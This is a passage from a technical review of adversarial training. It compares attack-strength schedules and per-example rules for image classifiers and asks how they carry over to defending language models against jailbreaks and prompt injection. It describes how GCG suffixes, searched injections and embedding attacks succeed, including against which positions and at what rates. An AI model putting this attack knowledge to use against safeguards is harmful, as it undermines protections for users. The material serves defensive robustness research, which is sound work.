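The nearest equivalent of FGSM is the one-step version of CAPO, which resisted GCG about as well as the ten-step version. This is limited evidence against a collapse, which would first show up under small shifts of the embeddings, inside the radius used in training, where GCG does not search. An embedding attack with the same radius and many more steps would test for this, but Xhonneux and colleagues do not report one for the one-step model.

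*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a method for protecting a frozen language model against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email, web page or other text the model has to read. 500-step GCG succeeded on all 50 test items without protection and on 36 with the basic version of the method. Following a suggestion from the AI model Claude Fable 5.1, the researchers then trained the protection against a continuous attack, and GCG failed on most items. After another 100 training steps, it still succeeded on only 9. So resistance didn't collapse between these two points, but the tests can't show what happened earlier or would have happened later. Only two items broke in both tests, which suggests that resistance on any single prompt is quite unstable even when the average barely changes.

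In *SecPO*, another defence against prompt injection, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared training Llama 3.1 8B on continuous attacks of five and ten steps. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into the injected text, in one of three positions, and optimised them to make the model obey the injection. Ten steps gave lower ASR than five in every position (for example, 2.2% instead of 3.3% when the embeddings sat between sentences). But in that position, the score on a difficult knowledge test fell from 45.2% to 25.9%. Training on ordinary injected text, with no optimisation, did better than training on any of these attacks, with an ASR of 1.8% and almost no loss of knowledge. The test attacks were simple fixed templates, so this experiment couldn't have revealed catastrophic overfitting.

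Language models may also avoid the collapse because their adversarial training is short. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's classifier collapsed after roughly 2,500 updates, and Teymourian and colleagues' after about 3,800. Chen and colleagues' full training run has 19,157 examples in batches of 256, or about 75 updates. The comparison is rough, since the language model was already trained and the classifiers started from scratch. Still, the absence of a collapse in short runs may not carry over to longer training with a low-compute attack.

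A proper test would copy what Wong and colleagues did for images. At the end of each epoch, they ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With a step size of 16/255, this raised final robust accuracy from zero to 40.4%, though accuracy on ordinary images was only 70.9%.

To check a language model for catastrophic overfitting, one could save a copy at regular intervals during training and measure the attack success rate (ASR) of both the training attack and a much stronger attack on the same prompts. The stronger attack would have the same radius but use, say, 200 steps from several random starting points. Catastrophic overfitting would show up as a sudden jump in the stronger attack's ASR while the training attack's ASR stayed low. Some of the prompts should come from the training set, because a slow decline in robustness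 only on new prompts would point to robust overfitting instead. Running GCG on a few of the saved copies would show whether the loss of robustness extends to attacks in real text.

The stronger attack needs a limit. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeed, whatever the defence, so their attack success rate (ASR) would stay close to 100% throughout training and hide any collapse. Limiting the attack to a radius may not be enough, because the successful attacks barely changed the embeddings' length or direction. The researchers instead let the attack change only some of the numbers in each embedding, such as 112 of 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, and restricted how precisely it could set them.

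Another possible warning sign takes less compute to check. Teymourian and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at the point where the attack starts and the gradient at the attacked image. The similarity is near 1 when the loss rises in a straight line and drops toward 0 as the loss bends. In one FGSM run, the drop began at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Training already computes both gradients, so the measure adds almost no computation. The same calculation should work on embeddings, but its value for language models is untested.

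### When the attack stops succeeding

A weak attack can also become useless without any collapse. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer with probability p on an attacked example, and its loss is −log p. The gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's output score is proportional to 1 − p, so an attack that lowers p to 0.5 produces a gradient fifty times as large as one that leaves p at 0.99. The weaker attack takes just as long to run, but the model learns almost nothing from it.

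Howe and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained text classifiers against GCG. The classifiers did jobs such as spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and choosing the less harmful of two chatbot conversations. They came from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion). The attack added ten tokens to the end of each text. With a fixed number of steps, the attack hardly ever succeeded in later rounds of training, so the team raised the number of steps k in a straight line:

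$$k=k_{\text{start}}+\frac{r}{R}\,(k_{\text{end}}-k_{\text{start}})$$

Here r is the current round and R is the total number of rounds. The number of GCG steps rose from 8 to 64, so halfway through training it was 8 + ½ × 56 = 36. Models with about a billion parameters trained for eight rounds, so they reached 36 steps in round 4. All examples in a round got the same number of steps, so attack strength was set by round rather than for each example.

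Each round works like this:

1. Attack 200 examples, using the current model, and add the results to a pool that keeps growing.
2. Build a training set of 1,000 examples. Up to 800 come from the pool, and the rest come from 20,000 ordinary examples.
3. Train the model on this set, save a copy and start the next round.

By round 4 the pool holds 800 examples, and after that the team has to choose among them. They rank the examples once by loss and once by how recent the attack is, with higher ranks for higher loss and more recent attacks, then average the two ranks. An example with average rank i gets a weight of exp(0.005 i), so ranking about 140 places higher doubles its chance of being picked, and ranking 700 places higher multiplies it by about 33.

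This sampling changes an example's weight, not the strength of its attack. It probably helps with the same problem as the schedule, because old attacks the model has learned to resist have low loss and mostly drop out of training.

Howe and colleagues explain the schedule only briefly, in an appendix, and they report no full comparison with fixed strength. Their explanation is believable, but we can't tell from it whether the schedule made the models more robust than 64 steps from the beginning would have. We also can't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the sampling.

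The schedule also makes the study's comparison of model sizes harder to interpret. To use similar amounts of computation on each model, the team trained the largest Pythia model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. Attack strength depends on r/R, so in round 5 the largest model was trained against attacks of 64 steps and the smallest against attacks of about 13. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation to reach a given level of robustness. They may have needed fewer rounds partly because they were trained against stronger attacks sooner.

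Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model that generates text. For each training example, another language model proposed eight injections at a time and improved them over 30 rounds, for a total of 240 candidates. They trained on the candidate that came closest to making the current model obey, even if it failed. With the SecPO loss, the search rarely found an effective injection after about the 30th of roughly 75 updates, so the attack mostly failed for more than half of the training run.

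A different search with up to 800 candidates still succeeded against the finished model on 12.3% of test examples. This suggests that the model could have learned more from a stronger attack late in training, but nobody has tried raising the number of candidates above 240 partway through. A low success rate in training can therefore mean that the model is robust, that the attack has become too weak, or even that catastrophic overfitting has set in, and only testing with a stronger attack can show which.

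### Does resistance carry over to stronger attacks?

In Howe and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training also protected classifiers against attacks moderately stronger than those used in training. The training attacks had up to 64 steps, and models of every size became more resistant to GCG with 128 steps. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. This is some evidence against catastrophic overfitting in these classifiers, since a model with that problem should fail when the attack gets twice as many steps.

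The results were much worse when the training attack did not use gradients. The random-token attack fills the ten-token suffix with random tokens and keeps trying new ones until the model makes a mistake or the attempts run out. During training, it was allowed up to 1,024 attempts per example at first and 2,048 by the end. Training small Pythia models this way reduced GCG's attack success rate from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

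Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned something simple from the random tokens, such as that a text can end in nonsense. Larger models may have already known this and needed a more sophisticated attack to improve further. The small models thus improved more partly because they started with a higher attack success rate, and it is easier to bring that rate down from nearly 100% than to push it below 50%.

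The clearest example in a chat model comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B once on injections from fixed templates and once on the best of 240 searched injections. Both runs used the same data and the same loss, DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another while staying close to the original model. The test attacks were fixed templates, two searches with up to 800 candidates per example (Genetic and TAP), and PISmith, which trains an attacking model against each defended model and then gets ten tries. The table gives ASR in per cent.

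| Training | Fixed templates | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Template injections, DPO loss | 1.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Searched injections, DPO loss | 2.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Searched injections, SecPO loss | 1.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

A developer who tested only with fixed templates would have judged the two DPO models about equally secure, and might even have picked the weaker one, because the gap appears only under the three stronger attacks. None of those three was used in training, so the model trained on searched injections hadn't just learned to resist the attack it was trained on.

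The model trained on templates resists a weak attack but fails against strong ones. This is not catastrophic overfitting, in which a model first gains resistance to strong attacks and then loses it. The original model had no resistance to the strong attacks, and template training added only a little.

The two DPO rows fairly compare a weak attack with a strong one, each fixed throughout training. They show that a stronger attack can help a great deal, but they are not evidence for changing strength during training or fitting it to each example. The last row also changes the loss. DPO keeps the model close to the original model's insecure behaviour on injected text, whereas SecPO uses the original model's behaviour on the same text without the injection.

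Strong training examples can still help a model they were not made for. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 27B on injections they had found against Llama. With the same DPO loss, using these injections instead of template injections lowered the attack success rate of the Genetic search from 93.7% to 60.9% and that of PISmith from 94.0% to 6.5%. The gain against the Genetic search may have been much smaller because the injections were too weak for Qwen, but the study didn't search for injections against Qwen during training, so it has no comparison that could test this.

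Howe and colleagues also tested whether training on GCG protects against BEAST, an attack that builds a suffix one token at a time. At each step, BEAST keeps the seven most promising suffixes and tries seven possible next tokens for each. Resistance carried over well at every model size and kept improving with more training. But BEAST is the weaker attack, especially with the reduced settings in this study, so the result shows only that training on a strong attack helps against a weaker one.

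Models were harder to defend when the attack moved the adversarial tokens, which GCG training had always put at the end of the text. When the attack inserted them 90% of the way through, large Pythia spam classifiers kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The smallest Qwen model resisted the attack at this position on spam, but not on the harder task of choosing the less harmful conversation. When the attack put the tokens at the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted it, though the team ran this test only once per model because it took so much compute.

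A trained model can fail against a new attack even if the training attack wasn't too weak. An attack at the beginning of a text is different from one at the end, but not necessarily stronger, and more GCG steps on suffixes would probably not have prepared the models for an attack at the beginning.

Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack either. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

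Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs to reach an attack success rate of 2% against an adversarially trained spam classifier. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the computation the attacker needed, but less than doubled it. For a given model size, a developer who relies only on more adversarial training therefore has to increase computation faster than the attacker does. The defender's disadvantage was greater against kinds of attack not used in training. It shrank as model size increased, and the team thinks defence could eventually require less computation than attack if that trend continues.

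## How do rules that set strength per example work?

A fixed attack can be too strong for some training examples and too weak for others. Around 2018, researchers in image classification began to set the attack strength separately for each image. Their early rules seemed effective until a tougher test attack came out in 2020. Several later rules have held up better, mostly by making the attack stronger on hard images.

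### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each answer, and the border between regions is called the decision boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define an image's margin as the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get it wrong:

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min\|\delta\|\quad\text{such that the model gets }x+\delta\text{ wrong}$$

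Suppose the model misclassifies image A once it is perturbed by 0.5 and image B once it is perturbed by 2.0, but training uses a fixed attack radius of 1.0 for every image. The attack on A can go twice as far as necessary and may end deep inside the region of another class. The attack on B gets only halfway to the decision boundary, so the model learns little from it.

An attack that is too strong can change an example's correct label. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) shows a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird that turns into something like a deer within the usual radius of 8/255. A model that learns to answer "bird" everywhere inside that radius will get some real deer wrong. Other images keep their class under much larger changes.

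Ding and colleagues also prove that fixed-radius training raises a lower bound on an image's margin if the radius is smaller than that margin. If the radius is larger, training raises only an upper bound, so the image may end up no safer than before. They also measured the margins of 500 training images. After training at a fixed ℓ2 radius of 2.5, 37.8% still had margins below 0.05, while some safe images had moved even further from the boundary. With their per-example method, 20.4% had margins below 0.05.

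### Raising and lowering the radius

Balaji and colleagues' method, instance adaptive adversarial training, stores a radius ε for each image and adjusts it on every pass through the data:

1. For about the first 10 passes, attack every image at the same radius. An untrained model gets most images wrong, so without this warm-up the radii would shrink very quickly.
2. After that, attack each image at a slightly larger radius, ε + γ. If the model still gets it right, the new candidate radius is ε + γ.
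3. If the model gets it wrong, attack again at ε. Keep ε if the model now gets it right, and otherwise make the candidate ε − γ.
4. Smooth the change by setting the new radius to (1 − β)ε + β × candidate.
5. Attack the image at the new radius and train on the result. If the model gets the image wrong even without an attack, train on the original instead.

Here is what happens to A and B with γ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, if both start at 1.0 and the model doesn't change.

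| Pass | Attacks on A | New radius for A | Attacks on B | New radius for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeed at 1.4 and 1.0 | 0.8 | Fails at 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Succeed at 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.6 | Fails at 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Succeed at 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails at 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Succeeds at 0.8, fails at 0.4 | 0.4 | Succeeds at 2.0, fails at 1.6 | 1.6 |

Both radii settle a little below the point where the image flips. In real training the model keeps changing, so the radii change too. If training moves A's flipping point out to 0.9, the next attack at 0.8 fails and A's radius rises to 0.6. The method is slower because each image needs two or three attacks per pass instead of one.

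On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, the rule raised clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary images) from 83.2% to 87.3%, while robust accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%. Balaji and colleagues also trained models at each fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and the adaptive model had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. This is a good control because it rules out a smaller fixed radius doing just as well.

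On a larger network, clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.3% (90.7% elsewhere in the paper), and robust accuracy under PGD attacks rose from 44.8% to 46.5%. But accuracy under attacks built on a second copy of the model fell from 62.8% to 58.2%, so the gain in robustness is less certain than the PGD result suggests.

The rule's trade-off is clearer on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Using the rule instead of a fixed strength of 16/255 raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7%, and its accuracy under changes of up to 4/255 by a similar amount. But it lowered accuracy under changes of up to 16/255 from 35.8% to 22.7%.

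### Stopping near the boundary

Ding and colleagues' method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), looks for the boundary directly instead of approaching it over several passes:

1. Sort each batch into images the model gets right and images it gets wrong. Train on the wrong ones without an attack.
2. Attack each remaining image with PGD, using the length of the change found for it last time as the radius. This gives a direction in which to change the image.
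3. Search along that direction for the point where the answer flips, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The result approximates the shortest successful change.
4. If that change is shorter than a limit d_max, add the changed image to the training batch. Images with larger margins get no adversarial training on this pass.
5. Update the model on both the original and the changed images.

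With a limit above 2.0, A gets a change of 0.5 and B gets a change of 2.0.

On CIFAR-10, a model trained with MMA at a limit of 32/255 had a clean accuracy of 84.4%. Its robust accuracy was 47.2% under attacks of 8/255 and 18.9% under attacks of 16/255. Training at a fixed 8/255 gave 85.1%, 46.5% and 12.3% on the same three measures. Training at a fixed 16/255 raised accuracy under the larger attack to 22.7% but lowered clean accuracy to 68.9%.

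The same experiments include one of the few direct tests of scheduled strength. Training at a fixed radius of 24/255 gave a clean accuracy of about 11%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. When the radius grew steadily from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 passes, clean accuracy reached 58.4% and robust accuracy at 8/255 reached 41.1%. The same schedule made almost no difference when the final radius was 8/255. Increasing the radius gradually therefore seems to matter mainly when the final radius is too large for an untrained model.

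Friendly adversarial training is simpler. It comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, who were worried that full-strength attacks push images of different classes into each other's regions, where no classifier can separate them. The attack works like this:

1. Run PGD inside a fixed radius and check the model's answer at each step.
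2. Once the answer is wrong, take τ more steps and stop. The team recommends a τ between 0 and 3.
3. If the answer never becomes wrong, use the image as it stands after the last permitted step.

With a radius of 1.0 and steps of 0.25, the attack on A succeeds after two steps. It stops at 0.5 if τ = 0 and at 0.75 if τ = 1. The attack on B never succeeds, so it uses the full radius of 1.0. Friendly training can therefore weaken an attack at a given radius but never strengthen it. Attacks still get stronger as training goes on, because a more robust model takes more steps to fool. The method also saves computation on easy images by skipping the remaining steps.

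On a large network, friendly training with a radius of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 87.3% for standard adversarial training. Its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was also slightly higher (46.1% against 45.8%). Raising the radius to 16/255 gave 87.0% clean accuracy and 49.9% robust accuracy. However, the figures for standard training came from an earlier paper, so differences in training setup could explain part of the gain.

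### The AutoAttack objection

Most of these results come from tests with PGD, which can make a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to PGD's fixed step size, which is often a poor choice, and to its usual loss, which has almost no gradient when the model is very confident.

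Croce and Hein's alternative, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. Another searches for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and the last tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models (not counting those with a random component). For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

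MMA's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared. Its robust accuracy was 41.4%, compared with 44.0% for the original adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. The attack using the usual loss left MMA with 50.1%, but an attack that steered images toward particular wrong answers reduced it to 41.7%. The same two attacks left Mądry's model with 44.8% and 44.3%. This suggests that MMA made the model hard to attack in the usual way without making it equally robust to other attacks. But on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, MMA was ahead by 91.4% to 88.5%.

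These two models may have differed in more than their training attack. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) compared MMA with standard training on the same kind of network, with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay. MMA did slightly better under 20-step PGD (57.1% against 56.1%) but much worse under AutoAttack (44.5% against 51.9%).

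Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found a similar problem with friendly training. They ran it with the same settings as their standard baseline and increased τ by one at two points during training. Clean accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, and accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by less than 1 point. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%, depending on when τ increased. Testing only with PGD would have suggested that clean accuracy improved with almost no loss of robustness.

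Comparisons across papers are also hard to trust because, in the same study, a slightly different weight decay, a routine setting that keeps a model's parameters small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Most of the gains reported for per-example rules are smaller than that. Pang and colleagues also tried growing the radius from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 passes. This changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.3 points, consistent with Ding and colleagues' finding that a schedule does little at 8/255.

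Balaji and colleagues published their rule before AutoAttack existed. They tested with up to 1,000 PGD steps, but adding steps doesn't help if the loss steers the search in the wrong direction, so the small drop in robustness they reported may also be an underestimate.

### Strengthening the attack on hard images

Weakening the attack on easy images and strengthening it on hard ones are separate choices, and they may have different effects. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, tested them separately. Their method sets a target loss ρ and gives each image whatever radius is needed to reach it:

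1. If the loss on the original image is already at least ρ, train on the image without an attack.
2. Otherwise, allow a radius of 2/255 and take up to three PGD steps, stopping as soon as the loss reaches ρ.
3. If the loss is still too low, widen the radius by another 2/255 and continue from there, up to a maximum radius.

A typical target is ρ = 1.5, at which the model gives the right answer a probability of about 22%. If the attacks on A and B both just reach this target, the two images have about the same loss and so influence training to a similar degree. At a fixed radius of 1.0, A would influence training much more than B. The method therefore changes the weight of each example as well as the strength of the attack.

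In one version of the experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the usual maximum of 8/255 and only weakened the attack on easy images. Clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.0%, accuracy under 20-step PGD barely changed, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.2% to 45.5%. In another version, they strengthened the attack on hard images only. The best of 19 settings, with a maximum radius of 14/255 and a target of 1.7, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.6 points, to 48.9%, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points, to 76.4%, which is a poor trade.

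Those figures are for the best version of each model saved during training. By the end of training, the standard model had dropped to 42.9% under AutoAttack because of robust overfitting, while the model with strengthened attacks was still at 47.2%. Yu and colleagues think a fixed radius contributes to robust overfitting because the attack becomes relatively weaker as the model improves. They may well be right, but a developer can avoid most of the loss by saving the best version. The journal version, *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (April 2026), reports a substantial improvement over standard training. The 2022 results support that claim for models at the end of training, but much less for the best saved versions.

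Fakorede and colleagues got larger gains with a rule that needs no search for the boundary:

1. Train for 80 of the 110 passes at half the usual radius, 4/255.
2. After that, calculate a score m for each original image. This is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one.
3. Set the image's radius from its score, then attack and train as usual:

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha m}$$

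With α = 0.58, the value used for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the radius ranges from about 4.5/255 for an image the model gets confidently wrong to 14.3/255 for one it gets confidently right. If the base radius in our example is 1.0, and A has a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0.9, A gets a radius of 1.06 and B gets 1.69. The attack on A is slightly stronger than before, even though A flips at 0.5, because the rule weakens the attack only on images the model gets wrong.

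On ResNet-18, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.0% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 83.8%. Robustness gains were similar or larger on a bigger network and two other image datasets. A variant that scores images by the spread of the model's probabilities did about as well.

The improvement looks real, but it may not come from fitting strength to each image. The method trains for a long period at half the radius, then uses a larger average radius than the baseline's 8/255. Isolating the effect of per-image strength would require comparing the method with a model that has the same initial period and then trains at one fixed radius equal to that average.

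The adaptive step size method (ATAS) keeps the radius fixed at 8/255 and changes how far a one-step attack moves. Its purpose is to prevent catastrophic overfitting by taking smaller steps on images with large loss gradients. For each image, *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* does the following:

1. Start from the changed image left over from the previous pass.
2. Measure the size of the loss gradient there, and update a running average v of its square.
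3. Set the step size to γ / (c + √v), where c = 0.01 and γ = 0.01 × 16/255.
4. Take one step of that size, trim the total change to the radius and train on the result.

With these settings, an image whose gradient is close to zero gets a step of 16/255. The step falls to 8/255 when √v is 0.01 and to 4/255 when √v is 0.03. The attack already computes the gradient, so the rule adds hardly any computation.

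ATTA is a good control for this method because it differs only in using the same step size for every image. On ResNet-18, the adaptive step raised AutoAttack accuracy from 42.5% to 45.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.2% to 81.2%. On a larger network, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 46.8% to 48.7% with no loss of clean accuracy. Training with ten-step PGD gave 46.0% on ResNet-18 but took about four times as long.

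The adaptive method's gain of nearly 3 points is unlikely to come from a better average step size, even though the control kept its default step size. Scaling all the adaptive steps up by two-thirds changed AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.4 points. This is probably the best evidence here for setting strength per example.

The paper's theoretical argument is weaker. It compares upper bounds on the error for a simplified problem, where the loss is convex in the model's parameters and concave in the input, and concludes that adaptive steps always converge faster. But the comparison seems to put a factor of (1 − β)^(1/4), where β = 0.5 controls the running average, on the wrong side. With the factor corrected, the adaptive bound is better only if gradient sizes vary enough between images that their root mean square is at least 19% above their mean. This may well hold in practice, since the researchers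 find that a few images have much larger gradients than the rest.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255. The first number in each pair is for the fixed-strength baseline and the second is for the per-example rule. The PGD tests used 10 or 20 steps. All rows are for ResNet-18 except MMA, for which Fakorede and colleagues used a larger network.

| Rule | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
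|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly training (best of three schedules for τ) | 82.5 → 86.5 | 53.6 → 52.7 | 48.5 → 46.6 |
| MMA | 86.2 → 86.3 | 56.1 → 57.1 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| Target loss, weaker on easy images | 82.0 → 83.0 | 52.6 → 52.9 | 48.2 → 45.5 |
| Target loss, stronger on hard images | 82.0 → 76.4 | 52.6 → 56.3 | 48.2 → 48.9 |
| Vulnerability-aware radius | 84.1 → 83.8 | 52.7 → 56.3 | 48.0 → 50.0 |
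| Adaptive step size | 82.2 → 81.2 | 47.5 → 50.0 | 42.5 → 45.4 |

The damage in the first three rows would not have shown up under PGD. PGD also gave too large a benefit for stronger attacks on hard images, a gain of 3.7 points compared with 0.6 under AutoAttack.

### What carries over to language models

MMA's "shortest successful change" has no obvious equivalent for a chat model's refusals. An image classifier's answer flips at a definite point, and running the model once shows whether it has flipped. A refusal has no single boundary like this, because a chat model can refuse in thousands of ways, give a harmful answer in thousands of others, or begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. To define a margin, researchers would need a substitute, such as the shift at which one particular harmful answer becomes more likely than one particular refusal. The result would depend on the two texts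 they chose, so the same request could seem safe when measured with one harmful answer and vulnerable with another.

Rules based on losses or gradients are easier to transfer to language models because they don't need a decision boundary. A continuous attack could widen its radius until the loss on the refusal reached a target, or set its step size from the gradient at the embeddings. For a classifier with ten classes, the target has a reference point, since giving every class equal probability produces a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. Yu and colleagues found that training failed with targets above 2.2. The loss on a whole sentence has no such reference point, so the target would have to be found by trial and error.

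Embedding shifts can also be scaled smoothly, so the raise-or-lower rule could work on them much as it does on images. Role-play prompts and tokens can't be scaled this way, so a rule for discrete attacks would have to change the number of attack steps, tokens or attempts instead. For example, it might double the GCG steps on a request after a failed attack and halve them after a success. But this kind of search is partly random, so if an attack works 30% of the time, a single failure is weak evidence of how robust the model is on that request.

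Averaging over several attacks would help, but language models are often trained for only a few passes over the data. The continuous adversarial training of Xhonneux and colleagues used five. In the example with A and B, the radii took three passes to settle, even with large adjustments and a model that didn't change. A rule that searches again on every pass, like friendly training or the target-loss method, doesn't need several passes to settle.

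The original reason for using weaker attacks on some images is also less convincing for harmful requests, because the model should refuse them however someone disguises them. The closest equivalent to the bird that turns into a deer is probably an embedding shift so large that the model represents the request as a harmless one. Training the model to refuse after such a shift could make it refuse harmless requests too. A limit on strength for each request might help, but the size of the shift needed to make a request look harmless to the model probably varies between requests, and none of these image rules measures it.

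## Does adapting to each example beat a fixed setting in language models?

No one seems to have tested this directly in language models. A direct test would train two copies of a model to refuse harmful requests, one with a radius or number of attack steps fitted to each request, and the other with a fixed setting of the same average strength. The published evidence is indirect. One study fits a perturbation to each input, but to help models handle rewording rather than resist jailbreaks. Others change how much each example counts, or how often or when the model trains on it, without adjusting attack strength.

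Recent methods mostly use one setting for every example. In their prompt-injection experiments, Chen and colleagues gave each example the same number of steps, either five or ten, and Fu and Wang gave each request the same radius. LATPC, from *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), also uses one strength setting for all requests. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) takes its R2D2 baseline from Howe and colleagues, so only the sampling depends on the example.

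Compute probably explains some of this. Attacks that search through real text already use more compute than any other part of training, and a rule that attacks each example two or three times to find the right strength would multiply that. Compute is a weaker explanation for continuous attacks, where ten attack steps on a whole batch take a few seconds.

In some existing methods, attack strength varies between examples as a side effect. Howe and colleagues' random-token attack stops once it succeeds, much as friendly adversarial training does, so an easy text might get three attempts and a hard one more than a thousand. But they didn't compare it with an attack that continues after succeeding, so we can't tell whether stopping early helped. *TAVAT* (2020) limits the perturbation of each token separately instead of limiting that of the whole text, but its purpose was to improve language understanding,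 and CAT's radius already applies to each token.

### Fitting a perturbation to each input

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) comes closest to a per-example strength rule. Fu and Barez wanted models to answer a question equally well however the user phrases it. In Llama 2 13B, the paraphrases that produced the worst answers tended to have activations further from those of the original question, though the correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was modest, at 0.36.

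Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), therefore looks for a large perturbation that leaves the meaning intact. It has no way to measure meaning, so it uses the loss on a good answer instead. If J₀ is the loss without the perturbation and J_δ the loss with it, the attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le c$$

where c is a small margin. There is no perturbation radius. In principle, an input whose loss barely reacts gets a large perturbation and a sensitive input gets a small one. Training works like this:

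1. Choose at random whether to attack an example or just train on it normally.
2. For an attack, add a perturbation δ to the activations at one layer. Lengthen δ, with a penalty for changing the loss. A multiplier μ, which belongs to this input alone, sets the size of the penalty.
3. Raise μ if the loss has gone up by more than c, and lower it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then hold δ fixed and train the model to give the good answer.

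The update for the multiplier is

$$\log\mu\leftarrow\log\mu+\alpha\,\mu\,(J_\delta-J_0-c)$$

With α = 1, c = 0.05 and μ starting at 1, an input whose loss rose by 0.25 gets a new μ of about 1.22, while one whose loss rose by 0.01 gets 0.96. The penalty therefore becomes stronger for the first input and weaker for the second.

The constraint barely changed the size of the perturbations. Fu and Barez tried margins of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 on Llama 3 8B, and the average perturbation grew steadily at all three. Only the multiplier depended on the margin, rising with the tightest and falling with the loosest. This is likely because activations contain thousands of numbers, so a perturbation can keep growing in directions that hardly affect the loss. If so, the number of steps and the learning rate largely determined the size of each perturbation, much as they would in a fixed-strength attack. The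 published curves are averages, though, so sizes may still have differed between inputs.

The change in the multiplier also suggests that the attacks were mild. On average, it rose when the margin was 0.01 and fell when the margin was 0.10, so the typical increase in loss was probably between those values. If the loss is an average over tokens, an increase of 0.1 lowers the typical probability of each token by about 10%.

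Fu and Barez compared LAP with ordinary fine-tuning and with LAT at a fixed perturbation limit. The test has 100 questions with ten paraphrases each. The table shows the percentage of the time a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's, both averaged over the paraphrases and for the worst paraphrase of each question.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, worst | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, worst |
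|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 | 1.4 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| LAT, fixed limit | 15.0 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 1.4 |
| LAP | 15.5 | 2.0 | 14.1 | 1.6 |

LAP was meant to improve performance on the worst paraphrases, but there it scored no better than fixed-limit LAT on Llama and only 0.2 points higher on Mistral. A separate set of LAP results for Llama 3 8B on the same benchmark gives 17.9 on average and 5.0 on the worst paraphrase. The two sets of results appear to be for the same method, yet they differ by more than LAP and LAT do. LAT is also an imperfect control, because its attack is designed to raise the loss, while LAP's is designed to grow without raising it.

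In that second set of results, a version with the multiplier fixed at zero, which removes the constraint, scored 16.7 on average and 1.6 on the worst paraphrase. The constraint may therefore have helped by changing the direction of the perturbations, even though it hardly changed their size. The amount of ordinary training seems to have mattered more, since the average fell to 11.4 without any.

### How WARDEN sets example weights

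Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN's reweighting to CAT, to CAPO, and to the mixture of text and embedding attacks that Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) call MixAT. In each batch, WARDEN looks for the weights that make the weighted loss as large as possible without straying too far from equal weights. For B attacked examples with losses L₁ to L_B, it solves

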